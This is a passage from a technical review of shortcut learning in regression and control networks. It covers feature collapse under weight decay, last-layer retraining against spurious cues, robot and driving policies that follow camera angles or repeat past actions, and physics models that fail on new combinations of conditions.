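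| Condition | Value in a collapsed layer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise suppression | 1 − Tr(UᵀΣU)/Tr(Σ) ≈ 0 | Almost all variation lies in n directions |
| Signal–target alignment | CKA(H, Y) ≈ 1 | The activations vary in the same pattern as the targets |
| Feature–weight alignment | (1/n) Σₖ cos θₖ ≈ 1 | The weights respond mainly to those n directions |
| Linear predictability | (1/N)‖H(H⁺Y) − Y‖² ≈ the network's own error | A linear readout predicts about as well as the whole network |

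Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of measurements while ignoring rotation and overall scale. The θₖ are the angles between the main directions of the activations and the main input directions of the weights.

Three of the data sets recorded how an expert controller moved simulated robots: a swimming chain of three segments, a two-jointed arm and a one-legged hopper. Eight-layer networks learned to reproduce the controller's two or three torques. Two larger convolutional networks worked from images. One predicted a car's speed and steering angle from images of a simulated road, and the other predicted a person's age from a photograph. Another network predicted four measured running times of a matrix multiplication program.

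In each network, collapse began at a layer before the last, and all four conditions held from that layer onwards. Collapse appeared only after the training and test errors had levelled off, which fits the slow effect of weight decay in the cart model.

The number of surviving directions depends on how the targets vary in the training data, not just on how many there are. The four running times of the same program rise and fall together, and the features collapsed to one direction instead of four. In a synthetic test, a target of ten numbers that depended on only two underlying quantities left two directions. If speed always varied in proportion to the first target in a narrow training set, adding speed as a second target would not keep a separate direction for it, because one direction would be enough to fit both.

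The conditions measure how much variation survives, which is not quite the same as what a probe could recover. Assuming that the variance is spread evenly over the main directions, Rangamani and Unal show that if noise suppression is within ε₁ of its ideal value and signal–target alignment is within ε₂, the part of the activations that the target cannot linearly explain has a relative size of at most √ε₁ + √ε₂. The paper describes this as a bound on the error in predicting the target from the activations, but the proof bounds the error in predicting the activations from the target, which is more relevant to erasure. With both deviations at 0.01, the bound is 0.2, so up to 4 per cent of the variance could still come from something other than the target.

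A linear probe can amplify a faint signal, so velocity might still be decodable from that remainder. Neither Rangamani and Unal nor Andriopoulos and colleagues report a probe for velocity. Fitting one to the activations before and after adding a little noise would show whether the velocity is gone for practical purposes.

### How much weight decay causes collapse

Rangamani and Unal trained the driving network with four strengths of weight decay. It collapsed at 0.005 but not at 0.0005, 0.00005 or zero. The networks that did not collapse also had low training and test errors, so accurate prediction doesn't require collapse.

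Andriopoulos and colleagues found collapse with very small weight decay, but they trained for much longer, with up to 1.5 million passes through the data for the robot arm. Judging by the cart model, the longer training could explain the difference. At the driving network's initial step size and momentum, decay of 0.00005 would halve an unneeded weight in about 139,000 steps, but the whole run lasted about 78,000. Decay of 0.0005 would halve it ten times faster, so training time explains the result at that setting less well, although the step size also shrank during training, which would have slowed the decay.

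Collapse can also occur without weight decay. In the network that predicted running times, the variation outside the target's directions fell towards zero even without decay, although the features and weights aligned only with it. Dong and colleagues produced collapse without weight decay through strong dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, whereas mild dropout tended to prevent collapse. At the same mild decay, deeper networks were more likely to collapse.

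Another of the paper's examples, in which a simulated robot hand had to move a ball, is less convincing. The features had far fewer dimensions than the target even without weight decay, but by the paper's estimates the inputs varied in only about 7 independent ways, compared with about 20 for the target. A network's features can't vary in more independent ways than its inputs, so the features' low dimension doesn't show that training removed anything.

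### When collapse makes predictions worse

Collapse can harm the original task if the last layers lose variation that the target needs. Dong and colleagues measure this with intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a data set. For example, points along a curved line in a plane have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though they spread in two directions.

To estimate it, they compare each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. If the points are spread evenly over that small region, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows

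F(μ) = 1 − μ⁻ᵈ,

where F(μ) is the share of points with a ratio up to μ and d is the intrinsic dimension. In one dimension, half the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In five dimensions only 1 in 32 do.

They then varied weight decay on several control tasks. In Halfcheetah, the network receives the joint positions and velocities of a two-legged running robot. In Cheetah-run, it infers the motion of a similar robot from three successive images. Both networks imitate an expert's actions, and each action consists of six numbers. The results below come from training on 20,000 examples. The targets' intrinsic dimension was 5.27 for Halfcheetah and 6.14 for Cheetah-run.

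| Task | Weight decay | Share of features outside six directions | Intrinsic dimension of features | Test error | Running score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 0 | 0.251 | 7.89 | 0.281 | – |
| Halfcheetah | 0.0001 | 0.166 | 7.86 | 0.265 | – |
| Halfcheetah | 0.001 | 0.034 | 6.17 | 0.352 | – |
| Halfcheetah | 0.01 | 0.001 | 3.50 | 0.703 | – |
| Cheetah-run | 0 | 0.645 | 9.79 | 3.352 | 28.9 |
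| Cheetah-run | 0.0005 | 0.021 | 6.43 | 2.377 | 34.3 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.001 | 0.023 | 5.45 | 2.210 | 55.4 |
| Cheetah-run | 0.01 | 0.007 | 3.76 | 2.725 | 14.4 |

These results are more mixed than the paper's abstract, which states that collapse in regression consistently degrades performance. For Halfcheetah, collapse clearly made predictions worse. For Cheetah-run, the best network had largely collapsed and scored almost twice as high as the network without weight decay, and only stronger collapse was harmful.

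Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount and quality of the data. With few examples or noisy targets, extra dimensions let a network fit details that don't carry over to new examples, so the best number of feature dimensions is close to the target's. With plenty of clean data, more dimensions are harmless or helpful. In both cases, features with fewer dimensions than the target do badly. The images in Cheetah-run contain many details that don't affect the correct action, so discarding information may help more there than in Halfcheetah, where the inputs already describe the robot's motion.

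They also prove that a smooth function of features with fewer dimensions than the target cannot produce every possible target. Some error is therefore unavoidable, but the proof doesn't establish how much, since a winding line can pass close to every point in a square. The experiments don't isolate the effect of dimension, because weight decay, dropout and depth also change other aspects of training. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

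Rangamani and Unal conclude the opposite, that collapse promotes generalisation, partly because their collapsed networks had similar errors on training and test data. But a network that fits neither set well can also have similar errors on both. Dong and colleagues found that errors on the training data also rose when the feature dimension fell.

These tests used new examples of the same task. They show when compression removes something the target needs, but not what happens when the robot or its environment changes.

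### Where networks lose the intended feature

Tsoy and Konstantinov measured how much of a shortcut's damage the later layers of an image classifier can repair. They joined earlier layers trained with a misleading cue to later layers trained on clean images, and trained both parts at the same time. The later layers could therefore adapt gradually as the earlier ones changed, which would not be possible if they were retrained only at the end.

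They call the damage that later layers cannot repair "forgetting", and measure how much each additional block of layers contributes to it. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the final linear layer accounted for 67 to 88 per cent of the forgetting when the cue was nearly always present, and the block before it accounted for most of the rest.

One network was trained to classify birds as landbirds or waterbirds using images whose backgrounds nearly always matched the type of bird. Its error on images with random backgrounds was 18.2 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent after training on clean data. Based on the reported shares, training the last layer alone on clean data would reduce the error to about 7.4 per cent, and training the last two blocks on clean data would reduce it to about 2.9 per cent.

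The last layer's share of the damage is, by definition, the part that a new last layer can repair, so the features needed for the repair are still available. The existing last layer gives them too little weight, which makes "forgetting" a misleading word for this share. Only the remaining 12 to 33 per cent of the damage could be erasure, and even there the features might survive in a form that a linear layer can't use.

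The optimiser and the frequency of the cue explained more of the differences in where forgetting occurred than the data set or the architecture did. The measurements helped predict the effect of freezing particular layers or changing their step size. They did not predict the effect of changing weight decay in those layers, so they don't show that weight decay caused the forgetting.

### Retraining only the last layer

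Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that replacing only the last layer can make a network rely less on a spurious cue. They trained a network in the usual way, froze everything except the last layer, and fitted a new one to a small set of examples in which the cue no longer predicted the label.

In the bird data, 240 of the 4,795 training photographs had a background that did not match the bird. After retraining, the network's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. For hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender was the misleading cue, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell by about four percentage points in both tests because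 the retrained layer relied less on the misleading cue.

The result held even for some cues that predicted the label perfectly in training. When the training data had no mismatched backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent, but the same network reached 94 per cent on birds against plain grey. That network was also pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise birds before it was trained on data where the background was enough to predict the label.

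Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a harder image. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks had zero accuracy on the worst group of mismatched pictures. A linear readout could still identify the harder image well if it was another digit or an item of clothing. It did much worse if the image was a car or a truck, unless the digit and label were mismatched in at least 1 per cent of the training pictures. The intended feature was therefore most at risk when the networks did not need it to fit the training data and it was much harder to learn than the simple digit.

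#### What later studies found

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compared ordinary training with a method that gives more weight to the group with the highest error. That method produced better classifiers, but the two methods did about equally well after last-layer retraining. Its advantage came mostly from how the last layer weighted the features, not from better features.

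However, *Freeze then Train* (2022) reports that ordinary training improves the underlying features a new last layer can use if the intended feature is less noisy than the misleading cue, and makes them worse if the intended feature is noisier. This could matter for physical quantities, because a network can often estimate an object's colour more precisely than its speed.

The misleading features also survive retraining. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that the part of a network that detects a strong misleading cue can persist through long training, and that retraining the last layer works by making the network rely less on that part. If the cue predicts the target again in later data, another round of retraining could restore the shortcut.

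In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when the new data are imbalanced in a similar way to the original training data. They suspected that collapse during the original training had biased the last layer, but they found no clear collapse on four standard benchmarks, even after training for more than three times the usual number of steps. Retraining helped mainly when the groups in the new data were better balanced, including when the method balanced them indirectly by giving more weight to certain examples. When the balance stayed the same, retraining did not consistently help.

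This helps explain why last-layer retraining worked for the classifiers but would fail after regression collapse. The classifiers had not collapsed, so a new last layer could still use other features. In the joint example, a new last layer would receive only multiples of the old torque, so it could not recover the velocity even with perfectly balanced data. A developer would have to retrain from before the first collapsed layer.

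## Robot and driving policies: how varied the demonstrations must be

Developers can also try to prevent shortcuts by collecting better data. A robot policy is a network that converts camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Many policies learn by imitating demonstrations in which a person or an expert controller performs a task. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, contains more than a million demonstrations, but policies trained on it can still learn shortcuts. Xing and colleagues tested three such policies in a simulator, instructing them to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went to pick up a can of cola instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

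### How separate datasets create a shortcut

Open X-Embodiment combines sub-datasets that different laboratories recorded in their own rooms with their own robots and cameras. Most of the sub-datasets cover fewer than ten tasks, and they share only 165 of about 182,000 instructions. A policy can therefore often predict the task from the room or the camera angle.

Xing and colleagues divide what a policy observes into task-relevant factors (u), which determine the correct action, and task-irrelevant factors (v). The instruction and the object's position are task-relevant, while the viewpoint and the background are task-irrelevant. Diversity is the variety of these factors within a sub-dataset, and disparity is how much they differ between sub-datasets.

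Their proof measures diversity by entropy, H, the average number of bits needed to specify a factor's value. Four equally common values have an entropy of 2 bits. Suppose there are two sub-datasets of equal size that have no values of u or v in common, and that u and v vary independently within each. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset a demonstration comes from, and this gives exactly one bit of information about u. As a share of the total variety, the dependence is

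2I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4),

where I is the mutual information and C is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets. Low diversity makes C small and the dependence strong.

In the following examples, each object has its own instruction, and all values within a sub-dataset are equally common.

| Contents of each sub-dataset | Dependence | Objects still possible once the viewpoint is known |
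|---|---|---|
| One object, one viewpoint | 1 | 1 |
| One object, four viewpoints | 0.5 | 1 |
| Four objects, one viewpoint | 0.5 | 4 |
| Four objects, four viewpoints | 0.33 | 4 |
| One object of its own and one shared object, one viewpoint | 0.4 | 2 |

The dependence is 0.5 both with one object and four viewpoints and with four objects and one viewpoint, but the policy needs the instruction only in the second case. In the first, the viewpoint still determines the object. Extra viewpoints can still help by making the shortcut harder to learn, but the formula does not include that effect.

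The last row shows how shared values reduce disparity. Xing and colleagues give an upper limit on the dependence that falls as shared values become more common, but their proof relies on the unstated assumption that each shared value is equally frequent in both sub-datasets. Suppose both contain the same two objects and two viewpoints, but object A and viewpoint A each appear 90 per cent of the time in the first and 10 per cent in the second. The stated limit is then zero, but the actual dependence is 0.32.

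Unequal frequencies also cause problems in practice. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a bookshelf task where demonstrations showed a vertical pull against both white and dark backgrounds, but their unequal numbers still linked a horizontal pull to the white background.

### Swapping the camera angles

Xing and colleagues tested their account on a simulated arm that puts a bowl on a plate. They trained policies on two sub-datasets, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles, then tested them with the angles swapped between the two sets of positions. When the ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies followed the camera angle and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together weakened the shortcut and eventually led to some successes. The researchers chose the ranges so that this change would show up in each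 policy, so the results show the direction of the effect but not how much variety a robot needs in general.

More variety in the demonstrations worsened performance when the variety was tied to the task. Raising the number of camera angles from two to ten, with a separate angle for each task, reduced the success rate of one policy, MiniVLA, to zero.

The tests on a real arm extended the earlier example in which each of two instructions came with its own camera position. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, and then swapped the two camera positions. Human judges scored each trial from 0 to 1 for how clearly the robot followed the camera angle instead of the instruction.

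| Training data | Success with cameras swapped | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 20% | 0.6 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 75% | 0 |
| The same two objects, plus artificial images from the other camera's position | 55% | 0.15 |

The third object brought both extra demonstrations and a link between the cameras, so the comparison does not separate their effects. The artificial images are better evidence because they broke the link between camera and task without adding new movements. Each condition had only about ten trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

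### Policies that ignore the instruction

*APT* (2026) gives a short argument for why a policy may ignore its instruction. Once the policy has the image, the instruction can reduce its uncertainty about the action by at most the uncertainty that remains about the instruction itself:

I(action; instruction | image) ≤ H(instruction | image).

If each scene almost always comes with the same instruction, the right-hand side is close to zero and ignoring the instruction barely raises the training loss. The fit then hardly needs the instruction, just as it hardly needs the ball's speed when the drop height barely varies. This problem may not show up in ordinary tests. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for one trained with them.

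Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) measured this failure directly in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. In training, they always paired each of two tasks with its own visual cue. At test time, they swapped the cues, so the instruction for each task came with the other task's cue. The shortcut rate is the percentage of these swapped trials in which the policy attempts the task that matches the cue rather than the instruction. A policy can also fail without taking the shortcut, for example by dropping the object.

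They then tried to make the cue less useful with a method they call task scrubbing. During training, a small classifier learns to identify the task from the policy's visual activations. The method reverses the classifier's gradient before it reaches the visual layers, so those layers learn to make the task harder to identify.

| Policy and cue | Success on crossed trials, before → after | Shortcut rate, before → after | Success on familiar pairs, before → after |
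|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated, camera angle | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5, simulated, camera angle | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| SmolVLA, simulated, camera angle | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π0, simulated, background colour | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
| SmolVLA-V1, real robot, cup colour and background | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

SmolVLA initially succeeded in only 10 per cent of crossed trials but never took the shortcut in them, so a low success rate on crossed trials is not enough by itself to identify a shortcut. The results also depend on more than the data, because some versions of SmolVLA often took the shortcut when the researchers replaced the pretrained network that processes images and text but kept the same demonstrations.

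Despite its name, task scrubbing leaves the cue in the network. Linear probes fitted after training could still decode the task from the visual activations. Gerigk and colleagues think the method works because the visual signal keeps changing during training, which makes the instruction more reliable than the visual signal.

In one of three runs with π0.5, the method failed and the shortcut rate stayed at about 90 per cent. The researchers chose the method's strength partly by its success on crossed trials, which probably makes the results look better than they should, as in the test of the penalty against gradient starvation. All the tests involved only two tasks.

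Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, instead built scenes that each allow several tasks, so the image does not determine which task is correct. When π0.5 completed a task, it was the correct one 88 per cent of the time on familiar tasks but only 44 per cent of the time with kinds of object absent from training. Training that requires a policy to use the instruction therefore does not ensure that it can follow instructions about new objects.

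### Repeating the last action

A policy that receives several recent frames can also learn the shortcut of repeating the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. Suppose an expert driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 30 seconds, and the policy has to predict every tenth of a second whether the driver brakes or accelerates. Repeating the previous action gives the right answer every time except when the light turns green. But when the policy drives the car, the previous action is its own, so once the car has stopped, it never starts again.

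The policy can infer the previous action from how the view changes between frames. The shortcut here is the car's own motion, so the easiest predictor to learn can be a dynamic variable. The policy neglects the colour of the light, which is visible in a single frame.

Wen and colleagues expect the problem when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily recover past actions from its inputs. They trained policies for six simulated robots and measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. For all six, the policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a hopping robot, the prediction error was about one-eighth of the expert's. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to perform worse, but a robot that has fallen over or never started moving will produce predictable actions whatever caused the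 failure.

Giving a policy more history can improve its predictions on held-out expert demonstrations while making the robot perform worse. These demonstrations do not reveal the shortcut, because the previous action in them is always the expert's.

### Priming and what later studies found

Removing the history is a poor solution because a single frame does not show how fast the car is moving. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) proposes a remedy called priming. One part of the network estimates the action from the current frame alone, and the main part receives this estimate along with all the frames. The estimate makes it easy for the network to learn a fairly good answer that doesn't depend on the previous action.

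They tested it in a driving simulator with dense traffic and 100 routes.

| Method | Routes completed | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Recent frames | 34.1 | 36.1 |
| Current frame only | 13.1 | 11.1 |
| Recent frames, with training against copying (the 2020 remedy) | 31.2 | 35.3 |
| Recent frames, with expert corrections | 42.7 | 23.0 |
| Priming | 49.3 | 12.0 |

A timeout means the car didn't crash but failed to arrive in time, often because it never restarted after a stop. When the policy received only the current frame, the car rarely got stuck but often sped and crashed. Priming largely avoided both problems. It even outperformed a method in which an expert supplies the correct actions for situations the policy itself reaches.

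Priming depends on choosing the right input to emphasise. In a simple test, networks were trained on noisy values of 1.5x⁵ + 2x for x between 0 and 1, where 1.5x⁴ + 2x fits almost as well. A network that also received x⁵ as an input followed the correct curve between 1 and 2, but one that received x⁴ followed 1.5x⁴ + 2x.

Policies can also misuse history by relying too little on past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared older policies, which predict a single best action, with diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise. The older policies copied past actions too much, but the actions of diffusion policies depended on past actions much less than the expert's did. The researchers therefore trained diffusion policies to reconstruct past actions as well as predict future ones, almost the opposite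 of the 2020 remedy. This roughly tripled the average success rate of policies with long histories.

In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that the main problem is the narrow range of histories in the demonstrations. Experts rarely make mistakes, so a policy that misses a button has a history unlike any in training. A quantity that can be decoded on the training distribution may therefore be unavailable when the robot needs it. In one task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit code. Training it also to report how many buttons it had pressed made that number easier to recover on expert demonstrations, but on the policy's own attempts the accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and the robot's success rate fell from 56 to 19 per cent.

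Policies that predicted more actions at once depended less on misleading features of the history. A plausible reason is that repeating the last action is a good guess for the next moment but a poor one for a long sequence. Sobol Mark and colleagues improved results further by giving the policy only a few important past frames, such as those in which the robot pressed a button.

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that long histories often cause little harm if the network design is suitable and there are enough demonstrations. The harm was greatest with few demonstrations and tasks that require delicate movements, such as pushing a block. They suggest that earlier studies blamed long histories partly because those studies used a poorly suited network.

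#### A high driving score without seeing the traffic

A driving policy needs to see the current scene only if the test requires it to react to that scene. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a policy's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. The policy still received the car's speed, acceleration and route command, but nothing about the current traffic. On NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, it scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the same design with cameras.

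NAVSIM scores a plan covering only four seconds, and the car's initial motion often shows that the human driver has already begun to brake. The Bench2Drive benchmark starts the car from rest and lets it drive whole routes. There, the policy successfully completed 9.5 per cent of routes without cameras and 30.5 per cent with them. These results suggest that a high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that camera-based policies react to traffic, though they do not show that such policies ignore it.

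### When more data helps

If every demonstration of a task comes from the same camera, recording twice as many does not weaken the link between camera and task. The compression account of simplicity bias also predicts that more data will not make a network switch rules when both rules fit equally well. Copying the previous action is different because expert demonstrations usually include a few moments when the action changes. More demonstrations supply more of these exceptions, which may be one reason the disadvantage of long histories shrank with more data in experiments by Agarwal and colleagues. As with the exceptional carts, a small share of such examples can make a large difference.

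Adding a separate dataset can create a link between factors that were independent. Suppose a laboratory films four objects equally often from each of four viewpoints, so object and viewpoint are independent. If it adds an equally large dataset with four other objects and four other viewpoints, the dependence between object and viewpoint rises from 0 to 0.33. It reaches 0.5 with four such datasets in total and 0.6 with eight. The dependence rises even though each dataset adds variety, because each viewpoint appears with only four of the objects.

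Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found this effect in chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect diseases using images from one hospital, then added images from a second, and tested on both. In 47 of 108 comparisons, the extra data lowered accuracy for the group diagnosed least accurately, such as sick patients from one hospital. The disease was more common at one hospital than at the other, and the images contained signs of which hospital they came from. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for sick patients at the hospital where the disease was more common and for healthy patients at the other, and fell for the rest. Discarding images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals often but not always helped.

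Robot studies mostly find that the variety of demonstrations matters more than their quantity. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites an experiment with the policy RT-1 in which removing a quarter of the tasks, which made up only 3 per cent of the data, harmed generalisation as much as removing up to 49 per cent of the data. *EgoVerse* (2026) reports that, beyond a moderate amount, more recordings of the same scenes brought diminishing returns, while new scenes still helped.

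*HubEgo-100K* cites a 2026 study that kept the number of video clips at 200,000 and found no consistent gain from more varied scenes, objects or interactions alone. Counts of scenes or objects do not show whether they vary independently of the task. A laboratory can break a link between camera and task by filming the same tasks from several cameras, in similar proportions, before adding new tasks or rooms.

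## Models of fluids and other physical systems: attempts to keep the physics in use

Networks that simulate fluids, waves and chemical reactions can also learn from data in which two factors always vary together, as robot policies do when each task has its own camera angle. Developers train a physics foundation model on simulations of many systems, hoping that one network can predict them all. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five designs on eight systems, including waves, turbulent flows and reacting chemicals. The designs were DPOT, GPhyT, MORPH, MPP and Poseidon. The Poseidon family includes the fluid model in which altering kinetic energy had almost no measured effect. Each network received five frames of a simulation and predicted the next ten.

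The researchers varied the complexity of the starting state and the time step between frames. For waves, complexity meant the number of initial peaks, from one to five. They changed the time step by keeping every frame of a simulation, or only every second, third, fourth or fifth. The training data contained only three of the 25 combinations: two peaks with every second frame, three peaks with every third, and four peaks with every fourth. A network could therefore infer the time step from the number of peaks without measuring how far the wave moved between frames, just as it could infer a ball's speed from its size in the clay films.

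Three training sets of equal size contained these combinations in different proportions. The table gives the average error over all networks and systems. The error is the size of the difference between the predicted and true fields divided by the size of the true field, so predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1.

| Test conditions | Mostly simple training data | Balanced | Mostly complex |
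|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations from training | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.224 |
| New combinations of familiar values | 0.298 | 0.282 | 0.283 |
| Complexity outside the training range | 0.304 | 0.287 | 0.288 |
| Time step outside the training range | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.424 |
| Both outside the training range | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.416 |

With balanced data, new combinations of familiar values raised the error by 25 per cent. The six new combinations contain each time step and each level of complexity equally often, as do the three familiar ones, so harder time steps or starting states alone can't explain the increase, though especially hard combinations could. The increase would be expected if the networks partly inferred the time step from the complexity, but Chu and colleagues did not examine the networks' activations. They also did not train any network on all nine combinations. Doing so would show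 how much of the error comes from the pairing.

All three training sets preserve the pairing, so more complex data could not have weakened it. Training on mostly complex data reduced the average error in every group by 3 to 7 per cent compared with training on mostly simple data. The researchers nevertheless conclude that it did not make the networks more robust, because they divide each network's error under changed conditions by its error under familiar ones. For unfamiliar time steps, this ratio rose from 4.3 to 5.0 only because the error under familiar conditions fell proportionally more. A few systems with very small errors under familiar conditions also inflate the average ratio; with balanced data, the average was 4.8 and the median was 1.9.

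Pretraining on other physical data helped some networks and harmed others. In 15 of 40 pairings of a design with a system, the pretrained network did worse than one of the same size trained from random weights. Pretraining cut Poseidon's error by 38 per cent on decaying turbulence but tripled it on the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading population. The largest version of a design did best in 23 of the 40 pairings, but the smallest did better than a larger version in a quarter of the comparisons between them.

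The type of system mattered far more. Even in familiar conditions, the median error for the Fisher–KPP equation was 0.011, while one version of MORPH had an error of 1.33 on waves, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. The error in the first frame had almost no correlation with how much the error then grew over ten frames, so an accurate first frame did not ensure a stable prediction.

### Failure to extend a correct rule

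Unfamiliar time steps increased the error much more than new combinations did, but the networks did not necessarily rely on a misleading cue. A network can use the right quantity and still fail outside the range it was trained on.

Consider a network that predicts how far a cart travels in one second from its speed v alone, using the rule

distance = 100 · tanh(v/100).

The tanh function is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at 1. At 6 metres per second the prediction is 5.99 metres, almost exactly right. At 40 metres per second it is 38.0 metres, and at 400 it is only 99.9. The network uses only speed to make its predictions, but they fall further below the true distance as speed increases.

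Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that the output of any network with one input and tanh or sigmoid units approaches a constant as the input grows, because the output is a weighted sum of units that each approach a constant. Such a network can't follow a law whose output keeps growing or oscillating. They contrast these networks with equations such as those for fluid flow, which describe both smooth and turbulent motion with the same few terms.

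The proof shows levelling-off only for inputs that grow without limit, a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The informal version of the theorem places the levelling-off at the edge of the training range. The cart rule is still within 5 per cent at 40 metres per second. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, continue in straight lines instead of levelling off. A network that predicts a pendulum one step at a time may never need to extrapolate, because the angle and angular velocity can stay within their training ranges however long the prediction runs.

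Dakhmouche and Gorji also trained small sigmoid networks on part of a sine wave. Beyond that part, an ordinary network had a mean squared error of 1.172, which is worse than the error of about 0.5 that always predicting zero would give over whole cycles. A network that summed subnetworks of different depths had an error of 0.082. Its output also levels off eventually, so the theorem does not explain its advantage. On electricity data, the same change reduced the error by 23 per cent over the shortest forecasting window and by 1 per cent over the longest.

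The broad definition of a shortcut covers both failure outside the training range and reliance on a wrong cue. These need different remedies, so the term is better reserved for reliance on a wrong cue. A researcher can tell the two apart by keeping every quantity within its training range and changing only the combinations. The rule 100 · tanh(v/100) passes this test, but the rule that gives most of its weight to a cart's size fails it.

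Under this narrower definition, the video generators' errors with unfamiliar speeds are failures of extrapolation, unless a feature other than speed caused them. The generators used a shortcut when they changed a ball's speed to match its colour. In the benchmark, the 25 per cent increase on new combinations is better evidence of a shortcut than the larger increase on unfamiliar time steps, which could come from a shortcut, a failure of extrapolation, or both.

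### Four repairs under familiar and changed conditions

Recent repairs address different causes. To counter what they call Deep Spurious Regression, Xu and colleagues give more weight to training examples in which the cue and the target form a rare combination. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Dynamics through Physics-Guided Augmentation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates extra examples to fill gaps in the data.

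Two other fixes change the network or its training objective. *Learning to Think in Physics* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies physical equations to a network's middle layers, because penalizing only the output may leave those layers free to use other features. *When Dynamics Models Read the Wrong Time Steps* (Wang, 2026) addresses networks that average over a long recording and so lose the brief events that determine the answer.

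The table gives one test of each repair. Lower numbers are better, and each row has its own unit.

| Repair | Test | Familiar conditions, baseline → repaired | Changed conditions, baseline → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting (Xu and colleagues) | Temperature from photographs, for combinations of camera and temperature absent from training | 2.27 → 2.38 | 5.22 → 4.78 |
| Extra examples (Xu, Wu and colleagues) | Fluid flow at lower viscosities | 0.1021 → 0.0714 | 0.1032 → 0.0772 |
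| Physics in middle layers (Jia and colleagues) | Design of structures with new supports | 9.24% → 7.21% | 7.93% → 5.05% |
| Focus on brief events (Wang) | Severity of gear damage when speed no longer indicates it | 0.052 → 0.072 | 0.404 → 0.286 |

Reweighting and the focus on brief events, like last-layer retraining, made networks less accurate where the cue worked and more accurate where it failed. The other two repairs also clearly reduced the error in familiar conditions, so a large part of their benefit may be unrelated to shortcuts.

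### Changing the training data

Because regression errors grow gradually, Xu and colleagues let examples with nearby targets influence each other's weights. They divide the target into narrow ranges, or bins, and count the training examples for each combination of bin b and attribute a, such as a temperature range and a camera. They then smooth the counts across similar attributes,

smoothed count(b, a) = Σ K(a, a′) · count(b, a′),

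where the sum runs over all attributes a′, and K is larger for more similar ones. An example's weight falls as this count rises, and also as the number of examples with nearby targets and the same attribute rises. A rare temperature for one camera therefore gets less extra weight if similar cameras recorded it often. One version of the method compares cameras by the temperatures in their photographs, and another by the network's own features. The table gives results for the version based on temperatures.

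The cart model shows why weighting can help. When 1 per cent of the carts were exceptional and weight decay was 0.01, the trained model's weight on speed was about 0.68 instead of 1. Counting each exceptional cart 20 times makes exceptions about 17 per cent of the weighted data and raises the weight on speed to 0.97. Reweighting could not help if there were no exceptional carts. The photographs are a less extreme case, because a camera with no examples at one temperature may have some at nearby ones.

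The gains were often modest. Over all the test photographs, the average temperature error fell from 3.68 to 3.54 degrees. Another method, which arranges features by temperature and does not use the camera labels, reached 3.49 and did slightly better on combinations absent from training. The largest improvement was in predicting the running times of computer programs, where the programming language was the misleading attribute. The average error fell from 269 to 243 milliseconds overall, and from 530 to 440 for rare combinations. Simpler reweighting reduced the overall error to 248 milliseconds.

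Developers can use reweighting without knowing the physical equations or the test conditions, but they must know which attribute is misleading and label it in every training example. Xu and colleagues measured only prediction errors, so the results do not show whether the networks computed new quantities or made better use of ones they already computed.

#### Generating more examples

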